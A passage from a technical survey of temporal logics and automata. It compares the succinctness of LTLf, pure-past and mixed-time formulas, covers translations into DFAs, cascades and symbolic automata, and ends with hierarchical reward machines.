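The third and fifth programs produced fewer than 30 states per formula on average. Ltl2dstar, which builds the same kind of automaton as Rabinizer, produced more than 1,000. The differences on single formulas are larger still. For the fairness condition (GF a₁ ∨ FG b₁) ∧ (GF a₂ ∨ FG b₂), ltl2dstar produced 4,385 states, Rabinizer 13 and ltl2ldba 5. With a third pair of the same form, ltl2dstar ran out of resources, while Rabinizer produced 198 states and ltl2ldba 9. A large automaton may therefore be due to the program rather than the formula, and these figures are only upper limits on the sizes that the formulas require. Programs that failed on the hardest formulas also have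 lower totals as a result, but none failed on more than three formulas, which is too few to explain differences of this size.

Cichoń and colleagues had proved the minimum number of states, so they could measure exactly how many extra states the translation tools produced. For two sequences of three events each, interleaved in any way, the smallest Büchi automaton has 16 states. The versions of LTL2BA and Spot they tested in 2009 produced automata with 25 and 31 states. Small automata could also take a long time to compute, and Spot needed about 20 minutes to find the 19-state automaton for GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF p₁₈.

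The way a formula is written also affects how long the translation takes. "At some moment p holds 19 times in a row, and at some moment q does too" has a minimal automaton of 400 states. When the formula nested its X operators, as in p ∧ X(p ∧ X(…)), LTL2BA found that automaton in 0.11 seconds. When the formula listed them separately, as in p ∧ X p ∧ X X p ∧ …, LTL2BA took almost 15 hours to find an automaton with the same number of states. Both programs have changed a great deal since then, so these times are a better guide to the difficulty of the problem than to the speed of present tools.

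Doubly exponential growth requires a formula that can refer back to any one of exponentially many earlier events. Formulas in the literature usually concern a few events and their order, which probably explains why their automata tend to be small. A more common cause of large automata is a long list of independent requirements joined by "and", because the numbers of states multiply, as they did for the robot's errands, which gave 2ⁿ and 3ⁿ states.

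Many practical formulas also express obligations, which have particularly simple deterministic automata. A safety property says that something bad never happens, and a guarantee property says that something good eventually happens. Obligations combine such properties using "and", "or" and "not". In an automaton for an obligation, the states on any cycle are either all accepting or all rejecting, so the automaton can be minimised in polynomial time, much like a DFA. Minimising deterministic Büchi automata in general is NP-hard.

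*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* reports how common such formulas are. Of 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected in 1998, 40 are obligations. Among 959 specifications from an annual competition for programs that construct controllers, at least 262 are obligations and 401 are not. The classifier could not decide the remaining 296, mostly because they were too large.

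The paper's translator follows the one-step route, uses the remaining condition as the state, and stores the transitions in a shared decision diagram. The test set had 494 obligation formulas: 310 instances of 17 patterns that can grow to any size, 76 from the literature and 108 from the competition. The new translator was faster than its predecessor in Spot and than two other programs, often by a factor of ten or more. The 76 formulas from the literature were easy for all of them. Minimising the automata afterwards took almost no time, which suggests that most were already close to minimal.

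The exceptions were the corrected formulas of Kupferman and Rosenberg, on which an older method in Spot was faster. For the O(n log n) family with n = 3, the new translator built 7,559 states and reduced them to 6,207, one more than Tourneur and Duret-Lutz counted, probably because they left out a rejecting state. The older method built a nondeterministic automaton with 1,381 states, used the subset construction to turn it into a deterministic one with 6,454, and reduced that to the same 6,207. It was faster because it had to check conditions for equivalence only while building the nondeterministic automaton.

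## What past-time operators save

Doubly exponential growth comes from formulas that refer to labels the automaton has not read yet, as repeat-of-last does. A formula that refers only to earlier labels does not cause this growth, because the automaton has already read those labels.

### Operators that look backwards

Each future operator has a past counterpart:

- Y φ ("yesterday φ") holds at moment i if i is not the first moment and φ holds at i−1;
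- O φ ("once φ") holds at i if φ holds at i or at some earlier moment;
- H φ ("historically φ") holds at i if φ holds at i and at every earlier moment;
- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") holds at i if ψ holds at some moment j, at or before i, and φ holds at every moment after j up to and including i.

Y and S are enough, since O φ abbreviates true S φ and H φ abbreviates ¬O ¬φ. Y φ is false at the first moment for every φ, so the formula ¬Y true, abbreviated "first", holds only at that moment.

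A pure-past formula has to hold at the last moment of a trace, and De Giacomo and colleagues give several tasks that are natural to state from that moment. "The task is done, and since its decontamination the robot has stayed in clean areas" becomes done ∧ (clean S decontaminated). "The robot is at location B and has passed through A" becomes b ∧ O a, which has 4 symbols. The LTLf formula for the same task, F(a ∧ F(b ∧ last)), has 7.

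Their bus-ticket rule needs more care. Every time you take the bus (b), you must have bought a new ticket (t) beforehand. In past form, this is

H(b → Y(¬b S t))

At every ride so far, someone looking back from the previous moment finds a purchase with no ride after it. In LTLf the rule becomes

¬(¬t U b) ∧ G(b → (t ∨ ¬X(¬t U b)))

The first part of the LTLf formula requires a purchase before the first ride. The rest requires a purchase between each ride and the next ride, unless the passenger bought a ticket at the moment of the earlier ride. The past formula has 8 symbols and the LTLf formula has 17, because the LTLf formula needs a separate part for the first ride.

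The first moment is a common source of mistakes in past formulas. Markey's slides *Temporal logic with forgettable past* (2022) formalize the rule that a journal accepts a paper only after it has been submitted. The formula G ¬submit → G ¬accept is too weak, since it allows a paper to be accepted first and submitted later. Markey's past version is ¬F(accept ∧ Y H ¬submit), which the slides equate with ¬(¬submit U accept). The two differ when a paper is accepted at moment 0, which the past version allows because Y is false there. G(accept → Y O submit) rejects this case too.

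In these examples, past operators shorten the formula by a factor of only about two. The savings become exponential when the formula must compare many propositions at two distant moments, or when one translates the formula into a deterministic automaton.

### Why one exponential is enough

A monitoring program can evaluate a pure-past formula as the labels arrive by keeping one bit for each sub-formula, which records whether the sub-formula holds at the latest moment. When a new label arrives, the program updates the bits, starting with the shortest sub-formulas:

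- Y φ holds now if φ held a moment ago;
- O φ holds now if φ holds now or O φ held a moment ago;
- H φ holds now if φ holds now and either this is the first moment or H φ held a moment ago;
- φ S ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ S ψ held a moment ago.

A program can check a past-time formula by keeping one bit for each sub-formula, which records whether that sub-formula is true at the current step. The old bits and the new label determine the new bits, so the update is deterministic. A formula with m symbols has at most m sub-formulas and therefore at most 2ᵐ combinations of bits. With one more state for the start, a DFA needs at most 2ᵐ + 1 states.

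De Giacomo and colleagues obtain a single exponential in another way, with a three-step construction that uses a theorem Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer published in 1981.

1. Replace each past operator in the formula with its future counterpart: Y with X, S with U, O with F and H with G. The length stays the same. The new formula means something different, but a trace satisfies the old formula exactly when the reversed trace satisfies the new one.
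2. Build the alternating automaton for the new formula, which has about one state per sub-formula.
3. Build a DFA that reads the original trace from first to last and keeps a set V of states of the alternating automaton. V contains the states from which that automaton would accept the labels read so far, in reverse order.

The DFA keeps track of a set V, which contains the alternating automaton's states that accept the reverse of the trace read so far. At the start, these are the states that accept the empty trace. Suppose the reversed trace is w and the next label is a. The reversed trace then becomes a followed by w. The alternating automaton accepts it from a state q exactly when the states in V satisfy q's transition condition for a, so the DFA checks this condition for each q and puts the states that pass into the new V. It accepts when V contains the alternating automaton's initial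 state. If the alternating automaton has k states, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sets V, so the DFA needs at most 2ᵏ states.

Each state of the alternating automaton either accepts the labels already read or does not, so one set of states is enough, whereas the forward translation needed a set of sets.

### The repeat-of-first task

The repeat-of-first task, in which the first label has to occur again, has the pure-past formula

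O(Y true ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ Y O(first ∧ pᵢ)))

At any moment after the first, Y O(first ∧ pᵢ) holds exactly when pᵢ is in the first label. The formula therefore requires some moment after the first, up to and including the present, to agree with the first on all n propositions. It has 8n + 3 symbols, as many as the LTLf formula for repeat-of-last.

Artale and colleagues omit "Y true" here, as they omit "X true" in the formula for repeat-of-last. Their version therefore accepts every trace whose first label is empty, such as {}, {p₁}, because all n biconditionals hold at moment 0.

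If one swaps the operators in the corrected formula, the result is the LTLf formula for repeat-of-last, whose alternating automaton has 2n + 2 states. The sets V that can occur are easy to list:

- before the first label, V contains only the state that accepts when no label follows;
- after a first label a, V contains the n states that together describe a;
- once a has occurred again, V also contains the waiting state, which is the initial state, so the DFA accepts.

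For n = 3 and the trace {p₂, p₃}, {p₁}, {p₂, p₃}, the first label adds the states "lacks p₁", "contains p₂" and "contains p₃" to V. The second label leaves V unchanged. The last label also lacks p₁ and contains p₂ and p₃, so the waiting state is added to V and the DFA accepts.

This gives one set before the first label, 2ⁿ sets after the first label but before a match, and 2ⁿ sets after a match. The sets after a match can share one state because the task is already complete, which leaves 2ⁿ + 2 states. No DFA for the task has fewer, because the empty trace, the 2ⁿ traces with one label, and one trace that repeats a label must all reach different states. Only the last of these satisfies the task, and for any two of the others, some label completes the task for one but not the other.

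| n | Past formula, symbols | Conceivable sets V | Sets V that occur | Smallest DFA, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 | 64 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 256 | 17 | 10 |
| 4 | 35 | 1,024 | 33 | 18 |
| 7 | 59 | 65,536 | 257 | 130 |

At n = 7, reversing the task reduces the smallest DFA from about 6.8 × 10³⁸ states to 130.

### Neither logic is always shorter

Artale and colleagues showed that LTLf and the pure-past logic can each be exponentially more succinct than the other. The state counts above give a short proof.

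A pure-past formula for repeat-of-last with m symbols has a DFA with at most 2ᵐ + 1 states. As the previous section showed, every DFA for this task needs at least 2^(2ⁿ+1) − 1 states, so m must be at least 2ⁿ + 1. The LTLf formula has only 8n + 3 symbols.

Replacing each future operator in an LTLf formula for repeat-of-first with its past counterpart gives a pure-past formula of the same length for repeat-of-last. That formula therefore also has at least 2ⁿ + 1 symbols. The past formula for repeat-of-first has only 8n + 3.

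This lower bound first exceeds 8n + 3 at n = 6, where the two values are 65 and 51. At n = 10 they are 1,025 and 83, and at n = 20 they are 1,048,577 and 163. The bound also holds if one counts repeated sub-formulas only once, since the DFA needs only one bit for each distinct sub-formula.

The task can always be written in the unsuitable logic by listing the labels. For repeat-of-first, the LTLf formula has one disjunct for each of the 2ⁿ labels a, which holds if the first label is a and a occurs again later. If each label is written out as a conjunction of n propositions or their negations, the formula has 2ⁿ(5n + 2) − 1 symbols. That is 135 for n = 3 and 53,247 for n = 10, so the shortest LTLf formula for n = 10 has between 1,025 and 53,247 symbols.

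The published proof takes a different route and contains an error. If ψ is an LTLf formula for repeat-of-first, then F ψ means that some label occurs twice. An NFA with 2ⁿ + 2 states can recognize this property by guessing which label will come back, storing it, and accepting when it returns. Artale and colleagues incorrectly state that every NFA for the property needs a number of states doubly exponential in n. Their argument uses pairs of traces built from a set of labels and its complement. This shows that the NFA must be in different states for a set and for its complement, but not that all the sets need different states.

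The theorem can still be proved using the opposite property, that no label occurs twice, which ¬F ψ expresses with two more symbols than ψ. For each set S of labels, take a trace that lists the labels in S and then all the others. The NFA accepts this trace because no label repeats. If accepting runs for two different sets were in the same state after the first part, the NFA would also accept both traces made by exchanging the second parts, but one of these contains a label twice. The NFA therefore needs a different state for each of the 2^(2ⁿ) sets. Since LTLf formulas have NFAs of single-exponential size, ψ must be exponentially long.

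This repaired proof also covers formulas that mix past and future operators, which counting DFA states does not. On finite traces, these formulas too have NFAs of single-exponential size, so they also need exponential length to say that some label occurs twice, even though a small NFA exists for that property.

### Formulas that mix past and future

An infinite trace has no last moment at which to evaluate a pure-past formula, so logicians add past operators to LTL and evaluate the combined formula at moment 0. Gabbay, building on Kamp's work, proved that every such formula has an equivalent without past operators. The two formulas are guaranteed to agree only at moment 0. For example, a U b and F(b ∧ H(a ∨ b)) agree there but can differ at later moments, because H also covers the moments before the one where the formula is evaluated.

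Rewriting a temporal formula without past-time operators can make it exponentially longer. The usual reference for this result is Markey's note *Temporal Logic with Past is Exponentially More Succinct* (2003). Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen had published it a year earlier in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* (2002), and wrote that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first proof.

The proof uses propositions p₀, p₁, …, pₙ and the property that every moment that agrees with the first on p₁, …, pₙ also agrees with it on p₀. In the house example, p₀ could mean that the alarm is armed. Whenever the lights, locks and heating are as they were at the start, the alarm must be as it was at the start too. With past operators, this takes 7n + 7 symbols:

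G(⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ O(first ∧ pᵢ)) → (p₀ ↔ O(first ∧ p₀)))

Suppose φ is an equivalent LTL formula without past operators. Then φ depends only on the present and the future, so evaluating it at a later moment is the same as evaluating it on a sequence that starts there. G φ therefore holds exactly when any two moments that agree on p₁, …, pₙ also agree on p₀. Putting G in front adds only one symbol, so if φ were short, this stronger property would have a short formula too.

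Etessami, Vardi and Wilke (2002) had proved that every Büchi automaton for the stronger property has a number of states doubly exponential in n. There are 2^(2ⁿ) ways to assign a value of p₀ to each of the 2ⁿ combinations of p₁, …, pₙ. For each assignment, a block of labels can list every combination once with its assigned value of p₀, and the trace that repeats this block forever satisfies the property. If accepting runs for two different assignments were in the same state after the first block, the automaton would also accept a trace that starts with a block of one and continues forever with blocks of the other. Some combination would then occur with both values of p₀, which violates the property.

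Since LTL formulas have Büchi automata of single-exponential size, the length of φ must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ. Laroussinie and colleagues add that φ has on the order of 2ⁿ distinct sub-formulas, so storing repeated parts once does not close the gap. The gap remains even if the formula with past operators uses only F, O and Y. One can also encode all the propositions into a single one, but the operators must then be nested more deeply.

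Putting G in front of the past formula does not produce the stronger property. The G has no effect, because "first" still refers to moment 0 at later moments. Formulas that mix past and future also have Büchi automata of single-exponential size, so the stronger property needs an exponentially long formula even with past operators.

### Forgetting the past

Laroussinie and colleagues study an operator that removes this restriction. N φ ("from now on φ") holds at a moment if φ holds there after everything earlier in the trace is deleted. N has no effect on a formula without past operators.

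The formula G(alarm → O problem) means that an alarm must not ring unless there has been a problem. If the alarm has a reset button, one might want the rule to apply afresh after each reset. G(reset → G(alarm → O problem)) does not express this. It is true on a trace with a problem, then a reset, then an alarm, because the old problem still counts. The correct formula is G(reset → N G(alarm → O problem)), which is false on that trace because N discards the history before the reset.

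With N, a formula of 7n + 9 symbols can state that any two moments that agree on p₁, …, pₙ also agree on p₀. The formula is the past formula with G N in front. Without N, every formula for this property has length exponential in n, even with past operators. So LTL with past operators can be exponentially more succinct than LTL, and adding a single N can make formulas exponentially shorter again.

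The same operator gives a short formula for the repetition property from the finite-trace proof. F N F(Y true ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ Y O(first ∧ pᵢ))) has 8n + 5 symbols and is true exactly when some label occurs twice. N makes the moment selected by the first F the new first moment, and the rest of the formula requires a later moment with the same label.

Formulas with N can be shorter, but checking them can take more memory. Checking whether a system satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete with or without past operators, so it takes memory polynomial in the size of the input. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that adding N makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory, a result they describe as a surprise. Their hardness proof uses the same comparison as repeat-of-first. A path lists the cells of a grid with 2ᵐ columns row by row and gives each cell's column number in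 m bits. To compare a cell with the one above it, which comes 2ᵐ cells later, the formula uses N to forget everything before the cell, then finds the next cell with the same column number. Checking a formula with N against a single given path still takes only polynomial time.

### Translating future formulas into past ones

LTLf and pure-past formulas are equally expressive, so a task written in LTLf could be translated into past form to use the more efficient translation to a DFA. However, the best general method for translating LTLf into past form is very inefficient. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, it first builds the DFA, which can already be doubly exponential, and then turns it into a past formula using a method by Maler and Pnueli, which can add a third exponential. This last stage breaks the DFA into a chain of simple automata, in which each label either leaves every state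 unchanged or sends all states to the same one. Each automaton also depends on the states of those before it in the chain, which corresponds to nesting in the past formula.

The result can therefore be triply exponential in the length of the original formula, and the same bound holds for translating past formulas into future ones. The repeat tasks show that at least a single-exponential increase is unavoidable in each direction. They cannot show that a larger increase is necessary, because listing the 2ⁿ labels always gives a formula of single-exponential length for them.

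For formulas that use only X and F, with negation applied only to propositions, Artale, Geatti and colleagues give a translation algorithm with a single exponential increase in size in *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X,F] and LTL[X,G]* (2026). They call this translation "pastification". Over the infinite traces they consider, the result has the form F α, where α is a pure-past formula, and is true when some finite beginning of the trace satisfies α.

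The algorithm first rewrites the formula until each F applies to a conjunction. To move an X outwards, it replaces p ∧ X q with X(Y p ∧ q). It also splits an F over "or", as in their example F((p₁ → F q₁) ∧ (p₂ → F q₂)), which becomes

F(¬p₁ ∧ ¬p₂) ∨ F(¬p₂ ∧ F q₁) ∨ F(¬p₁ ∧ F q₂) ∨ F(F q₁ ∧ F q₂)

With n implications instead of two, this step produces 2ⁿ alternatives, which causes the exponential growth. The algorithm then builds a tree of which events must precede which, and converts it into a past formula whose size is at most quadratic in that of the rewritten one. For instance, F(¬p₂ ∧ F q₁) becomes F(q₁ ∧ O ¬p₂). No algorithm can avoid the exponential because, by an earlier proof, some formulas of this kind need past formulas of size 2^Ω(n).

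The paper implements it in about 500 lines of code in BLACK, a program for temporal reasoning. According to the paper, the triply exponential method has no known implementation, although its parts are decades old. One advantage of a past formula is that the monitoring program described above can run it directly, storing one bit per sub-formula, without listing the states of a DFA.

With "until", the gap may be larger than exponential. Artale and colleagues considered this question in their 2025 paper for properties that a finite beginning of the trace can establish. They proved that formulas of the form F α can be exponentially shorter than future formulas for such properties, and left the other direction open. Their candidate is the formula

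F((p₁ U q₁) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ U qₙ))

with 4n symbols. If pᵢ means that lamp i is on and qᵢ that room i is empty, it says that from some moment on, each lamp stays on until its room is empty. A past formula has to look back from a moment when all the rooms have emptied. "Since" can check a period during which a fixed set of lamps stayed on, but the set that must stay on shrinks as rooms empty, in an order that varies from trace to trace. The obvious past formula lists all n! orders, and Artale and colleagues conjecture that no formula with fewer than n! symbols will do. For n = 10, that would mean at least 3,628,800 symbols against 40.

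The conjecture concerns formulas written out in full. If repeated parts count only once, a past formula of size O(3ⁿ) is enough. It has one sub-formula for each set of rooms, which is true when the rooms in the set have emptied as required and the lamps in all the others have stayed on. The sub-formula for a set refers to those for smaller sets, and there are 3ⁿ pairs of a set and one of its subsets. Since n! grows faster than 3ⁿ, counting repeated parts once would make the gap smaller than the conjecture suggests, though possibly still exponential.

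### Effects on planning and synthesis

In reactive synthesis, a controller chooses the values of some propositions at every moment and its environment chooses the others. The problem is to decide whether the controller has a strategy that guarantees that the trace so far satisfies the formula at some moment. The standard method turns the formula into a DFA and solves a game on its states. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf formulas, so it can take doubly exponential time, but it is EXPTIME-complete for pure-past formulas, for which singly exponential time is enough. De Giacomo and colleagues report the same difference, measured in the length of the goal, for planning when actions have uncertain outcomes.

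For repeat-of-first, Artale and colleagues compare synthesis from a past formula with synthesis from an LTLf formula. The past formula has linear length, so synthesis takes at most exponential time. The LTLf formula is exponentially long, so an algorithm that takes doubly exponential time in the formula's length could take triply exponential time in n. That is only an upper bound, and a good translator does much better on this task. After the first label a, the formula that lists the labels reduces to the single condition that a occurs again. A program that uses the remaining condition as its state therefore builds only 2ⁿ + 2 states, the fewest possible. The real drawback is having to write and read an exponentially long formula.

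Past operators do not help with synthesis for repeat-of-last. The task's smallest DFA is doubly exponential in size however the task is written, and any past formula for it is exponentially long. Synthesis takes less computation for pure-past formulas because a short one can only describe a task whose DFA is at most single-exponential in size. Such a DFA can still be large. For example, the errand task of bringing n items in any order has the past formula O p₁ ∧ … ∧ O pₙ, which is as short as its LTLf counterpart, but the task's DFA has 2ⁿ states.

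When every action has a predictable outcome, the difference between the logics disappears. A planner then only has to find one sequence of actions that succeeds, so it can use an NFA and choose the automaton's transitions along with the actions. De Giacomo and colleagues note that planning in this case takes polynomial memory for both kinds of formula.

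## When the automaton is the shorter description

The formulas in the previous sections were mostly shorter than their automata, but the automaton is shorter for some tasks, the simplest of which only require counting labels. With no propositions, {} is the only label, so traces differ only in length and a task is a set of acceptable lengths.

Boker and colleagues calculate exactly how much longer formulas are than automata in this case, using a limit on which traces a formula can distinguish. If two traces differ only in how often one block of labels repeats, i times in one and j in the other, a formula that nests its temporal operators n deep has the same truth value on both whenever i and j are greater than n. With {} as the block, such a formula accepts either all lengths above n or none of them. A formula for "exactly 1,023 labels" must therefore nest at least 1,023 operators, since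 it is true at length 1,023 and false at 1,024.

A DFA for that task also has to count and is no shorter. For tasks without propositions, the shortest formula is at most a constant factor longer than the smallest DFA.

An NFA can be shorter than a formula because it can combine cycles of different lengths. For example, a task might accept only lengths that are sums of tens and elevens. An NFA with eleven states in a ring and one extra transition that skips a state recognises these lengths, since each trip round the ring takes ten or eleven labels. The largest unacceptable length is 89, so every formula for the task nests at least 89 operators. With k and k+1 in place of ten and eleven, the NFA has k+1 states and the formula nests at least k² − k − 1 operators. Boker and colleagues prove that the growth is at most quadratic.

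An alternating automaton needs only 20 states for "exactly 1,023 labels". It counts the labels in binary, with two states for each of ten digits, one for 0 and one for 1. To add 1 at each label, the transitions let each digit either flip, which requires all lower digits to be 0 afterwards, or stay, which requires at least one lower digit to be 1 afterwards. A wrong choice activates both states of some digit, and the automaton then cannot accept. Alternating automata built from formulas cannot count this way because their only cycles are loops from a state to itself, while here the two states of a digit lead to each other.

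### Testing whether an automaton has a formula

An automaton for "even length" has no LTLf equivalent, because it counts in a cycle. Testing a DFA for such cycles requires merging equivalent states first, because a DFA with redundant states can contain one even when an equivalent formula exists. For example, a two-state automaton that switches state on every label and accepts in both states accepts every trace, so it is equivalent to the formula "true".

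The next step is to write down where each label sends each state, and to compose these maps until no new ones appear. An automaton with n states has at most nⁿ maps, which is 27 for three states. The task has an LTLf formula exactly when no map moves states round a cycle of two or more states.

In a variant of the coffee task, stepping on a decoration spills the coffee, and the agent may fetch another. The DFA has three states: empty-handed, carrying and delivered. If the map induced by a sequence of labels had a cycle, it would have to swap "empty-handed" and "carrying". A label with a decoration sends both of those states to "empty-handed", and any later labels then send them to the same state. Without a decoration, the agent never loses its coffee, so "carrying" cannot return to "empty-handed". No such cycle exists, so the task has a temporal formula.

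### From a cascade to a formula

The usual way to find the formula is to split the automaton into a cascade, a list of simpler automata in which each one reads the current label and the states of all those before it. In a reset cascade, each input to a component either leaves its state unchanged or sets it to a state that depends only on that input. *Automata Cascades* (2022) uses a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to show that cascades of two-state reset components, called flip-flops, recognise exactly the properties that LTLf can define.

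The coffee-spilling task splits into two flip-flops:

- "carrying" switches on at a label with c and without d, and off at any label with d;
- "delivered" switches on at a label with o and without d, provided "carrying" was on just before, and never switches off.

The pair has four combinations for the DFA's three states, because both combinations with "delivered" on stand for the same state.

The state of a flip-flop depends only on the most recent label that set or cleared it. "Carrying" is therefore on if some label switched it on and no later label switched it off:

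¬d S (c ∧ ¬d)

"Delivered" needs no condition on later labels, so "since" becomes "once". It depends on the state of "carrying" before the current label, which calls for a "yesterday":

O(o ∧ ¬d ∧ Y(¬d S (c ∧ ¬d)))

This formula has 14 symbols. On the trace {c}, {d}, {c}, {o}, the inner formula is true, false, true and true at the four moments, so the whole formula is true at the last moment. On {c}, {d}, {o}, it is false, because the agent has lost its coffee by moment 1.

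A formula for a component's initial state needs an extra clause, because the component may be in that state before any label has sent it there. For "empty-handed" the formula is (¬(c ∧ ¬d) S d) ∨ H(¬d ∧ ¬(c ∧ ¬d)), where the clause after the ∨ covers traces on which neither c nor d has occurred.

### How long the formula can get

This recipe gives short formulas for short cascades, but a cascade can be much larger than the automaton it came from. Boker and colleagues use a decomposition theorem by which every counter-free DFA with n states has a reset cascade of at most 2ⁿ components, each with at most 2ⁿ states.

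Translating a cascade into a formula with only future operators takes a larger formula, because such a formula cannot refer to the past to determine which state a component is in. For each level of the cascade, Boker and colleagues define a formula that is true when the cascade gets from one combination of states to another without passing through a third. The formula for one level contains formulas for the level below, some nested inside others, so each level roughly squares the length and up to triples the nesting depth. With 2ⁿ levels, the formula can be doubly exponentially deep and triply exponentially long. For a three-state automaton, the bound allows eight levels and a nesting depth of 3⁸ = 6,561. The coffee-spilling task needs two levels, and its past formula nests three operators.

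That result is for infinite traces, where no bound with a fixed number of exponentials was known before. For finite traces, Wilke had given a translation from DFAs to LTL with a doubly exponential increase in size. The bound is also doubly exponential when formulas may use both past and future operators. Maler and Pnueli stated that the number of state combinations in the cascade is only singly exponential, which would remove one exponential, but Boker and colleagues could not find an explicit proof.

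The triply exponential bound for translating LTLf into past form does not depend on that missing proof. Swapping each future operator for its past counterpart gives a past formula for the reversed traces, and that formula has a DFA of singly exponential size. Wilke's translation turns this DFA into a future formula, which adds two more exponentials to the bound, and swapping the operators back gives the past formula for the original task.

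The known lower bounds are far below these upper bounds. In 2022, Boker and colleagues knew of no family of counter-free DFAs whose shortest formulas grow faster than linearly in the number of states. The repeat-of-first task does not provide one, because although its LTLf formulas have at least 2ⁿ + 1 symbols, its DFA has 2ⁿ + 2 states.

As with the lamps, counting only states can make an automaton look much shorter than a formula. For any set A of labels, the task "at some moment the label is in A" has a DFA with two states. With ten propositions there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such sets, but an alphabet of about twenty symbols gives fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ formulas of up to 200 symbols. Most of these two-state automata therefore have no equivalent formula that short. The complexity of these automata is in their edge conditions, which any written description must include.

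### Sharing repeated parts, and Σ-chains

Formulas built from cascades also repeat themselves. Imagine a row of switches with one signal s that sets them and one signal r that clears them, where each switch after the first responds only if the one before it was on. The formula for the first switch is φ₁ = ¬r S s, and for each later one it is

φᵢ = ¬(r ∧ Y φᵢ₋₁) S (s ∧ Y φᵢ₋₁)

Each formula contains the previous one twice, so the length more than doubles with each switch. Written out in full, φ₁₀ has 6,136 symbols. If identical parts are written only once, φ₁₀ has 49 nodes, and each new switch adds five. A shorter way of writing φ₁₀ in full may exist, but running the formula doesn't require it, because a monitoring program updates one bit per distinct sub-formula.

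Sharing does not help if the cascade is already exponentially large, which is common. The last of n two-state components reads the label and the states of the n−1 others, so it has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs for each label, and listing its transitions takes exponential space. *The Σ-Chain Product* (Borelli, Bresolin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting each component read only the label and the state of the component just before it. The row of switches is such a chain. With n components of at most m states each, a Σ-chain has at most n·m² transitions per label, so its size grows linearly with the number of components.

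Borelli and colleagues prove that Σ-chains of reset automata can be exponentially smaller than reset cascades, using the task "at least h labels". In the chain, the first component switches on at the first label, and each later component switches on one label after its predecessor. With one proposition and h = 10, the chain has 76 transitions and the smallest cascade has 4,092. An ordinary DFA needs 11 states and 22 transitions for the same task, and a temporal formula of nine Ys followed by "true" expresses it in ten symbols. The theorem therefore compares two ways of splitting an automaton, and neither is smaller than the unsplit DFA on this family of tasks.

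Chains save space over a DFA when a task has many independent parts. For the errand of bringing ten items in any order, the DFA has 1,024 states and 1,048,576 transitions. A chain of ten two-state components, each ignoring its predecessor, has 38,912 transitions.

A Σ-chain C of n reset automata over k propositions has an equivalent pure-past formula of size O(|C|·(k + n)), counting shared parts once, where |C| is the number of transitions in the chain. This is at most quadratic in |C|. Converting the chain into a cascade first would give a formula exponential in n, even with sharing. The recipe for flip-flops avoids this because the formulas for each component refer only to those of one other component. However, |C| is itself exponential in k, because it counts a transition for every label and k propositions give 2ᵏ labels.

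Nobody yet knows whether Σ-chains of reset automata can express every LTLf property. Borelli and colleagues can turn any cascade into a chain by making each component carry a copy of its predecessor's state, but updating the copy can require transitions that swap states, which reset automata lack. They show that finite unions of such chains cover all tasks whose smallest DFA has no cycles except self-loops. These include the original coffee task and the errands, because the agent never loses progress in them.

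### Automata that store bits instead of states

A symbolic automaton does not list its states. It stores a fixed number of bits, a formula for updating each bit from the old bits and the new label, and a formula that decides whether to accept. The repeat-of-first task needs n + 2 bits, all initially false. The bits m₁, …, mₙ hold the first label, "started" records whether there has been one, and "done" records whether it has come back:

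- started′ = true
- mᵢ′ = (started ∧ mᵢ) ∨ (¬started ∧ pᵢ), for each i
- done′ = done ∨ (started ∧ ⋀ᵢ (mᵢ ↔ pᵢ))

The automaton accepts when "done" is true. Its update and acceptance formulas have 12n + 5 symbols in total. For n = 7, that is 89 symbols, while the smallest DFA has 130 states. With 128 labels, the DFA has 16,640 transitions.

A pure-past formula supplies such bits, one per sub-formula, so no one has to design them by hand. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* notes that one can build the symbolic automaton from the formula in linear time. There may be more bits than necessary, and some combinations may never occur. In the example with n = 7, the nine bits have 512 combinations, and 257 of them occur.

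Storing the state as bits also narrows the largest gap so far. For n = 7, the smallest DFA for the repeat-of-last task has 2¹²⁹ − 1 states, but a symbolic automaton needs only 129 bits. It uses 128 to record which labels have occurred and one to record whether the latest label is a repeat. It cannot use fewer, because 128 bits have fewer combinations than the DFA has states. Its update formulas have just under 5,000 symbols. Storing bits reduces the automaton's growth in n from doubly exponential to exponential, but the temporal formula is still exponentially shorter. The formula has 59 symbols for n = 7, and for n = 20 the automaton would need over a million bits.

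The saving applies to building and storing the automaton and to running it on a trace. Questions about all possible traces remain hard. Synthesis from a pure-past formula is still EXPTIME-complete, since an algorithm may have to consider every combination of bits, and deciding whether any trace satisfies such a formula is PSPACE-complete. Solvers can represent sets of states compactly, for example in shared decision diagrams, which may help on particular tasks but does not change the worst case.

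### Reward machines that call one another

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues design reward machines that can call one another and test them on tasks inspired by the game Minecraft. In one task, an agent has to make paper and leather, in either order, before it can make a book. The machine for the book calls one machine for paper and another for leather.

A hierarchy of reward machines is a set of machines, one of which is the root, plus a "leaf" machine that returns immediately. Each edge carries a condition and the name of a machine to call. An ordinary edge calls the leaf. On any other edge, the called machine runs until it reaches its accepting state, and the caller then moves to the state at the end of the edge. A stack records where each unfinished call will resume. Starting a call does not consume a label, so the current label must satisfy both the condition on the calling edge and a condition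 on the first step inside the called machine. No machine may call itself, directly or through others. The leaf has height 0, and the height of any other machine is one more than the greatest height among the machines it calls.

Every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, built by replacing each calling edge with a copy of the called machine, starting with the lowest machines and working up.

To show how fast the flat machine can grow with the height of the root, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use h machines with three states each. The lowest waits for a label with a and then for a later label with b. Every other machine calls the one below it twice. If the flat version of one machine has N states, the flat version of the next has that machine's own 3 states plus two copies of the N − 2 states between the first and last states of the one below, which makes 2N − 1. The flat sizes are therefore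 3, 5, 9, 17 and, in general, 2ʰ + 1. Ten machines have 30 states and 20 edges in total, while the flat machine has 1,025 states and 1,024 edges.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues argue that the flat machine cannot be compressed because no state has more than one incoming edge. A more direct reason is that the machine must track how many of the 1,024 steps remain, so it needs a separate state for each number from 0 to 1,024.

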